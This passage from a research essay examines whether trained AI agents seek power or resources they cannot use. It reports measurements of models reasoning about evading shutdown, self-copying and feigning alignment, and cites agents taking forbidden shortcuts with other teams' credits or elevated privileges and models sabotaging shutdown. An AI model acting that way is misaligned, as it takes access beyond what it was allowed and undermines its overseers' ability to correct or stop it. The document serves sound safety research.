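Shard theorists expect some merging too. Udell suggests that shards capable of planning will get around simpler ones that conflict with them. If the capable shards could bargain perfectly, the agent would behave much as if it were maximising a single utility function. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine theses that another researcher drew from the theory, including that "agentic shards will seize power".

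This refers to power over the agent's own decisions, which isn't the same as a desire for power over the world. The shard that comes to dominate could be one that values chocolate. The agent's common policy has to suit each shard in the situations that activate that shard, but Udell points out that nothing determines what the policy does in other situations. Bargaining among shards therefore gives no particular reason to expect the agent to want useless resources.

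*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that training might favor influence-seeking in particular. As machine learning searches over policies that understand the world well, it may find some that seek influence. These would score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. The search may also be more likely to find such a policy than one with the specific goal the developers intended, because many different goals would lead a policy to seek influence.

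Christiano also finds reassurance in the gradual way training modifies policies that already work. A system may therefore be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Later, though, making the system seek a little more influence might improve its score as much as making it understand the intended goal a little better. Christiano didn't know how often influence-seeking policies would arise, but thought it very plausible that they would arise by default.

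The argument also relies on growth. Suppose a pattern that seeks influence makes 1% of the decisions in some large system, and its odds of making the next decision grow by 10% each round. After 49 rounds, it will make more than half of the decisions. Such growth requires the influence gained in one round to help in the next, which may be true of companies or of copies of a program competing for users. Within a single network, reward determines which habits grow, so a habit grows stronger only if it earns reward or leads the agent into situations where it will.

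Krakovna has raised the simpler possibility that power would be useful for most of the contextual goals a system might have. An agent with twenty separate goals could then seek money for all twenty, and from the outside it would look like an agent with one drive for money. Krakovna didn't see how to make this idea more precise. If it is right, whether an agent has one drive or many matters less for everyday safety. But the idea doesn't support premise 5, because each goal would give the agent a reason to want money only as long as money helped.

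### What each view predicts

These accounts predict different behavior from an agent in a new game. The table assumes that the agent understands the game and that fetching the resource takes a little effort.

| Test | One general drive | Many habits | Many goals served by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of resource, useful | Fetches it | Ignores it unless it looks familiar | Fetches it |
| Familiar resource, useless | Fetches it | Fetches it if the setting looks familiar | Leaves it |
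| New kind of resource, useless | Fetches it | Ignores it unless it looks familiar | Leaves it |
| Retraining against hoarding in one game | Hoards less in all games | Hoards less in that game | Hoards less in that game |

The third row is the best test for a general drive, because the agent's reason for fetching the resource can't be that it looks familiar or is useful. The agent would have to recognise the object as a resource, for instance from a written description, and also know that it can't use the object. The last row is less decisive, since a lesson from one game can spread to others that merely look similar.

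If Ngo is right that values become more systematic, an agent's results should move from the second column towards the first as training goes on. Testing this requires measuring the same agent repeatedly as it trains.

### A language model at sixteen points in training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, made repeated measurements of this kind on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The model was trained first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

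The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks from a test called InstrumentalEval. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and pretending to be aligned. A second language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind. These are some of the results:

| Stage of training | Tasks with such reasoning | Share of 76 |
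|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Step 1375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate rose from 25.0% to 46.1% at step 200 and then fell to 11.8%. But 10 of the 16 extra tasks at the peak had already appeared before reinforcement learning began. The peak may also be partly chance, because the rates just before and after it were much lower. The data are therefore weak evidence that early reinforcement learning raised the rate.

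The later fall is clearer. Between the end of imitation and the final model, 13 tasks stopped producing such reasoning and 3 started. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least 13 of the 16 would be stops about 1% of the time. A preliminary comparison on the larger 32B model also showed a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues checked whether harmful wording in the prompts explained the pattern, but removing its measurable effect did not change the difference between the imitation stage and the final model.

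The choice of judge matters a good deal. When Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o an average of 68.75% of the time, but only 55.3% at step 200. Given GPT-4o's rate of 46.1% at that step, two judges with unrelated verdicts could have agreed up to 54% of the time. The judges agreed most on the final model, at 88.2%. The test also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so if later copies reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have ended before reaching a conclusion.

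More importantly, the test measures the reasoning a model writes down rather than its goals. A model might describe how a system could avoid shutdown because the prompt invites it to, yet not try to avoid shutdown when it could. Alparslan and colleagues say that a positive score doesn't establish that the model has a matching internal goal or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts.

The fall is still evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning steadily makes a model talk more like a power-seeker. It is weaker evidence about training that rewards the use of resources. A maths problem seldom requires a model to acquire money or avoid shutdown, so premise 1 may have been false for most of this training. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on narrow, checkable tasks concentrates a model's behaviour on the kinds of reasoning that solve them. Training a model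 to run a business over many months would reward quite different behaviour.

Of the 19 tasks that produced such reasoning after imitation, only 8 still did at step 100 of reinforcement learning, while 20 others had started to. If one drive had simply grown stronger, most of the original 19 should still have produced it. This turnover hints at separate habits that depend on the prompt, although unreliable judging would also cause some of it. A more direct test would retrain one of these copies to accept shutdown and check whether its answers about hacking and self-copying also changed.

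## Do trained agents pursue resources and options they cannot use?

Premise 5 requires an agent to keep pursuing a resource or option that has become useless. Writing about gaining power is not enough, because a model can do that without giving anything up to get it. Several experiments come close to testing the premise, although most of their designers were studying something else. The results of each could have a more ordinary explanation.

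### Lessons from rats and levers

Animal psychologists have faced a similar problem since the 1980s. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food or because pressing has become a habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) says that a person's action can likewise come from a goal, a habit or both, so the action alone doesn't show what caused it.

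Outcome devaluation tests whether a rat presses a lever to get food or out of habit. The experimenter makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill, as *Predictive representations* (2024) describes, or by pairing the food with an injection that makes the rat ill, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn during the test that the lever leads to food it doesn't want. A rat that was pressing to get the food should press less, while one that was pressing out of habit should carry on. Rats tend to press less after moderate training but often carry on after extensive training.

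Contingency degradation leaves the food attractive and breaks its link with the lever. One measure of the link is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press}).$$

Suppose pressing brings food 5% of the time and waiting never does, so $\Delta P$ is 0.05. If the experimenter also starts delivering food 5% of the time when the rat doesn't press, $\Delta P$ falls to 0. The rat may still want the food, but pressing no longer makes food more likely.

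In the key maze, devaluation would mean that chests stop giving reward, and contingency degradation would mean that chests open without a key. Contingency degradation is the better model for a useless-means test because the chests still give reward, so every detour for a key delays it. Under devaluation, the agent has no reward left to pursue, so collecting keys delays nothing.

Researchers often identify habit with model-free learning, in which an agent acts on stored values and corrects them only through new experience. Newer accounts, according to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, trace habit to repetition instead. On the first account, an agent with a stored value for keys should fetch one by any route it can find. On the second, an agent that repeats old movements should fetch one only by a familiar route. Only the first agent wants keys regardless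 of context, even if that want doesn't come from planning.

### What a sound test needs

If an agent fetches a useless resource, several explanations compete with a context-free want. A sound test needs a control for each:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The resource might help later | End the game at a known point and carry nothing over |
| The agent doesn't know it is useless | Mark it, and check that the agent prefers an unmarked one when it needs one |
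| The agent is repeating practised movements | Put it where reaching it takes an unfamiliar route or action |
| The agent is exploring or making random errors | Offer an object that never had a use, at the same distance |
| The agent has nothing better to do | Make it give up reward to fetch the resource |

Together, the last two controls measure how much the agent still values a key it can no longer use. The experimenter raises the penalty for fetching the key until the agent fetches it only half the time, then does the same with a stone that never had a use. If that penalty is 0.05 for the key and 0.01 for the stone, the key's former usefulness accounts for the difference of 0.04. Without the stone, the experimenter would mistake some of the agent's curiosity or clumsiness for learned value.

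The experimenter also has to know that training did not reward the means itself. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent playing the Atari game Private Eye that moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and never caught him. Its learned reward function rewarded this movement, even though the game did not, so the movement was not useless by the standard used to train the agent.

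Finally, the experimenter should test the agent with learning turned off, to see what it retained from training, and then turn learning back on so that it can correct any false expectations.

### Keys and chests

The best-known experiment uses the maze game with keys and chests, which Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They then tested the agents, without further training, on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

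The agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although only half the keys could open anything. Occasionally they also chased keys they already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. An agent would sometimes spend the rest of a run trying to reach them while a chest was still shut. Langosco and colleagues summarise the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They don't give the rate of either behaviour, but the agents earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training.

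Collecting the extra keys reduced the agents' discounted reward only slightly. Their discount was 0.999 per step, so a 40-step detour lowers the value of the last chest from 1 to 0.96. An agent that makes this detour gives up 0.04 of a chest's value, which shows at most a very weak desire for the keys.

The agent missed out on a whole chest by chasing the displayed keys, but this looks more like confusion. It already held those keys, so it would have had no reason to go after them if it valued holding keys. The network seems to have been responding to the picture of a key. It also had no memory and received only the current frame, so it couldn't detect that it had been trying to reach the same keys for a hundred steps.

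There are at least three other explanations for the collecting. One, from Langosco and colleagues, is that keys are a less sparse target than chests. An agent wandering at random has to pick up a key before it can open a chest, so it encounters keys sooner and more often than the reward. This may explain how the agent came to pursue keys, but it leaves open whether the agent would still pursue them if it knew they were useless.

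Another possible explanation is a simple search rule. An agent that could see only the squares around it would do well in the training mazes by taking any key and opening any chest it saw, because there were so many chests that it would soon find one. In a maze full of keys, the same rule would leave it with a large surplus of keys, even though it doesn't prefer keys to chests. An agent that sees the whole maze needs this rule less, but it might learn something similar, such as heading for the nearest object it can use. Under that rule, it would open a chest when the chest is closer than the next key. Going out of its way for keys while a chest is still shut is evidence against the rule, and measuring the distances at each choice would test it directly.

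The simplest explanation is still a false expectation, since the agents had never seen a surplus of keys.

### Adding surplus keys to training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports a newer version of the experiment that bears on this last explanation. The usual training maze had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. A run ended when the agent had opened as many chests as it could, so collecting a surplus key could only delay the end. The network received loose keys and held keys in separate layers of its input, which should make them harder to confuse.

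The researchers varied the share of training mazes that had surplus keys, from zero to more than 10%. Agents trained on a random mixture of mazes kept collecting too many keys until that share reached about 10%. They carried more keys as their reward fell, so they weren't simply lost. In a similar game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, agents stopped pursuing the dish instead of the cheese once the two were separated in just 1% of training mazes.

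So the agents collected too many keys even when training had included some mazes with surplus keys. If these made up 1% of mazes and all runs lasted equally long, an agent trained for 400 million steps would spend about 4 million of them in mazes with a surplus. It could have learned from these what a surplus is, and it could see how many keys and chests there were. This makes a false expectation less likely, but still possible, since the network may have learned very little from such rare cases.

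The paper proves why rare cases may not be enough to remove a wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and an agent pursues the wrong goal in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes. Even if it earns nothing there, its average return falls by at most $\alpha$. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average can therefore leave the wrong goal in place whenever $\alpha$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Surplus keys make the problem worse because collecting them reduces the return so little. If it lowers the return by 5% in a tenth of the mazes, the average falls by only 0.5%. Chess networks misjudge fortress positions for much the same reason.

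One remedy is to train more often on mazes with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, the strongest method of this kind prevented over-collecting at every nonzero share of chest-scarce mazes they tested, down to one maze in 100,000. They did this with a program that checked 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect keys and open chests. When they instead estimated the best possible return from the agent's past scores, the same method did worse than random sampling. An agent seldom does well by luck where chests are scarce, so its past scores understated its regret in those mazes.

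These results are evidence against the idea that training can't remove an agent's want for extra resources. They also show that developers could easily miss such a want, because an agent can collect more than it can use and still get close to the best average score in training.

### Shields without monsters

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing whether agents pursue resources they cannot use. The agent moves on a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields are useless once the monsters are gone, and the agent can see the whole grid, so it can see when no monsters remain.

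Shah and colleagues trained some agents on runs of 25 steps and tested them on runs of 200. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroyed all of them soon afterwards. The agents then kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than agents trained on runs of 200 steps. Their behavior was somewhere between treating shields as always more important than apples and treating shields as important only when monsters were around.

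Unlike the key maze, this experiment compares the agents with random ones, and its agents had to give up apples worth 1 each to collect shields. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on runs of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields no more often than a random agent, so longer experience removed the habit. The experiment did not check what the agents knew, though. An agent that has hardly ever seen a grid without monsters may not have learned that shields are useless there, even though it can see that the monsters are gone.

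The result fits the linear example with a usability feature, where a useless resource lost most of its value only if training had included cases where resources were useless.

### Language models and useless keys

A language model can read what a key is for, so it may be easier to make sure that it knows a key is useless. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B a map made of text symbols and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. In one set of maps, the model needed a key to get through a door that blocked the way, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. Another set had a key but no door, and the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

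The useless key had little effect on the outcome, since the model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs. Of its moves that weren't on a shortest path, 75% were towards the key. But if a key lies away from the goal, any wrong move is likely to bring the model closer to it. Runs with a stone in place of the key would show how many of these moves were due to the key.

Arghal and colleagues did use such a comparison in a third set of maps. Each map had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and was paired with a matching map that had no key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half expected if it had no preference between the routes. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4% of runs against 75.5%), but that difference could easily be chance. Since the route with the key was no longer, the result shows that the model favoured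 keys, but not that it would give anything up to get one.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the task in the prompt. This is close to the five premises' account, except that the association may have come from text about games rather than from reward. A model that imitates human players would also pick up keys. Asking the model beforehand what the key could open would show whether it had recognized that there was no door.

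A model can also seek information it doesn't need. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then solved a sum. The prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values. It handled sums with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It was most likely copying the examples, which all included questions. This shows that a written instruction may not be enough to stop a practised routine.

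In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks on a computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. One shortcut moved cloud credits from another team's budget, and another ran a job under an account with higher privileges. Each task had eight versions. The rules permitted the shortcut in two of them, but it helped with the task in only one of those two, so comparing them isolates the effect of usefulness. An agent that wants credits or privileges for their own sake should take the shortcut about equally often in both versions, while an agent that treats them as means should not take it when it is useless.

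Across all eight versions, the models took the forbidden shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. The rate rose most when the official procedure couldn't succeed and the shortcut was the only way to finish. It was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the basic version, a difference of 33 cases with 210 runs per version. The other seven versions therefore had at most 53 cases in 1,470 runs, or 3.6%. This low average makes a strong, widespread desire for credits and privileges unlikely, and the increase suggests that the models mostly took shortcuts because they needed them to finish.

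Even so, the benchmark wasn't designed to measure what an agent would give up for a useless resource. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that apparent power-seeking may also come from unclear instructions. Earlier studies found that models often sabotaged a shutdown while working on maths problems, but later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

### Vanishing doors and surplus chocolate

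Two well-known experiments tested people in similar situations. In 2004 Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely published a study of a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Players had 100 clicks. A click inside a room won a small random sum, and moving to another room used up a click. The rooms paid about the same on average, so players had little to gain by moving. In one version, a door shrank whenever the player clicked elsewhere and eventually vanished unless the player went back to it.

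People moved around more when doors could vanish. Ariely later estimated that this cost them about 15% of their winnings. Shin and Ariely controlled for several of the explanations in the table above. People still kept doors open after they had practised, after they had learned what the rooms paid, and when each move had an explicit price. In the last experiment, they kept doors open even though they could bring back a vanished door, so doing so gave them no extra options. Shin and Ariely concluded that people were avoiding a loss rather than seeking flexibility. The doors still led to money, so these options were poor but usable.

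In 2013 Christopher Hsee and colleagues studied whether people earn more than they can use. Participants listened to pleasant music and could interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. Afterwards they had a few minutes to eat what they had earned, and they knew they couldn't take any away. When chocolates were easy to earn, people earned about eleven on average and ate about four.

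This experiment meets more of the requirements, because the surplus had no later use, people knew this in advance, and earning it meant listening to noise instead of music. A second group earned chocolates at a much lower rate and did about the same amount of work, so people seemed to work until they were tired rather than until they had enough. When people were prompted to think about what they would do with the chocolates, they earned fewer and enjoyed themselves more. This looks more like inattention than a desire for chocolates as such, because that desire should persist when people are reminded that the surplus is useless.

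### Two experiments that would settle more

The ideal experiment would use an agent that has learned what "useless" means but has never seen the resource itself become useless. Suppose researchers train agents on twenty games in which coins buy different things, such as keys, fuel or extra time. Some games show the balance as a row of coins, and others show it as a number. A grey band on any item means it is void. During training, the agents often see the band on keys, fuel and tickets, and fetching a void item always wastes time and lowers the reward. Half the agents also see the band on coins.

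The test uses new games in which every coin has a grey band. A void coin lies at the end of an unfamiliar side corridor, and each step towards it reduces a prize elsewhere. A void stone lies the same distance away in another corridor. Before the test, each agent must show that when it needs a coin, and a plain coin and a void one are equally close, it nearly always takes the plain one. An agent that passes can tell the coins apart and acts on the difference when it matters.

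If agents that never saw void coins in training still give up more to get a void coin than a void stone, premise 5 holds for them. If agents that saw void coins in some games also do this in new games, ordinary care with the training tasks isn't enough to prevent the problem. The test needn't be large. If agents fetch the stone in 10% of runs and the coin in 20%, 200 independent runs with each object would give a difference almost three times its standard error.

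The other experiment concerns options. An agent can reach a prize worth 1 through either of two halls. The short hall has a single door, which leads to the prize. The long hall has the same door and three extra ones, but walking through it costs an additional 0.05. The experimenter varies what the extra doors are:

| Extra doors | Agent that uses options as means | Agent that wants reachable options | Agent drawn to doors |
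|---|---|---|---|
| May lead to a better prize | Takes the long hall | Takes the long hall | Takes the long hall |
| Unlocked, but the rooms are visibly empty | Short hall | Takes the long hall | Takes the long hall |
| Visibly locked, with no key in the game | Short hall | Short hall | Takes the long hall |

The table assumes that the better prize is likely enough to justify giving up 0.05, and that the agent wants options or doors enough to give up that much for them. The middle row matters because a locked door isn't an option. Four unlocked doors give the agent 2 bits of empowerment, while one unlocked door and three locked ones give it none. An agent could therefore want options for their own sake and still ignore locked doors. An agent that gives up 0.05 for locked doors is responding to something that used to accompany options, as the key-collecting agents seemed to respond to pictures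 of keys. Replacing the locked doors with windows would show whether the agent simply prefers a wall with more features on it.

Each premise makes a separate prediction in these experiments, so a negative result would show where the argument fails:

| Premise | Void coins | Extra doors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Resources and options go with return | Agents saved during training earn more if they start with extra usable coins | They earn more if they have extra usable doors |
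| 2. The network represents them | A probe for the balance works in games it wasn't trained on | A probe for the number of usable doors works in new halls |
| 3. Value attaches to them directly | Adding void coins raises the value estimate | Adding doors to empty rooms raises it |
| 4. The estimate shapes behaviour | Lowering the estimate for coins makes the agent fetch fewer | Lowering the estimate for doors makes it take the long hall less |
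| 5. The tendency persists | The agent pays for void coins after passing the check | It pays for doors to rooms it can see are empty |

Premises 3 and 4 need separate measurements because an agent's actor and critic can disagree, as they did in CoinRun. If the actor fetched void coins while the critic correctly valued them at zero, the last row would be true even though the third and fourth were false.

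Researchers could run a version with language models by stating in the task that a budget has expired and nothing will carry over. The model would first have to explain what the remaining credits could buy. Claiming them would then use up steps it needs for the task. A worthless voucher that had never been useful would replace the stone. Running the test before and after training on long tasks that reward good use of money would show whether that training taught the model to value expired credits or whether it had already learned to from text.
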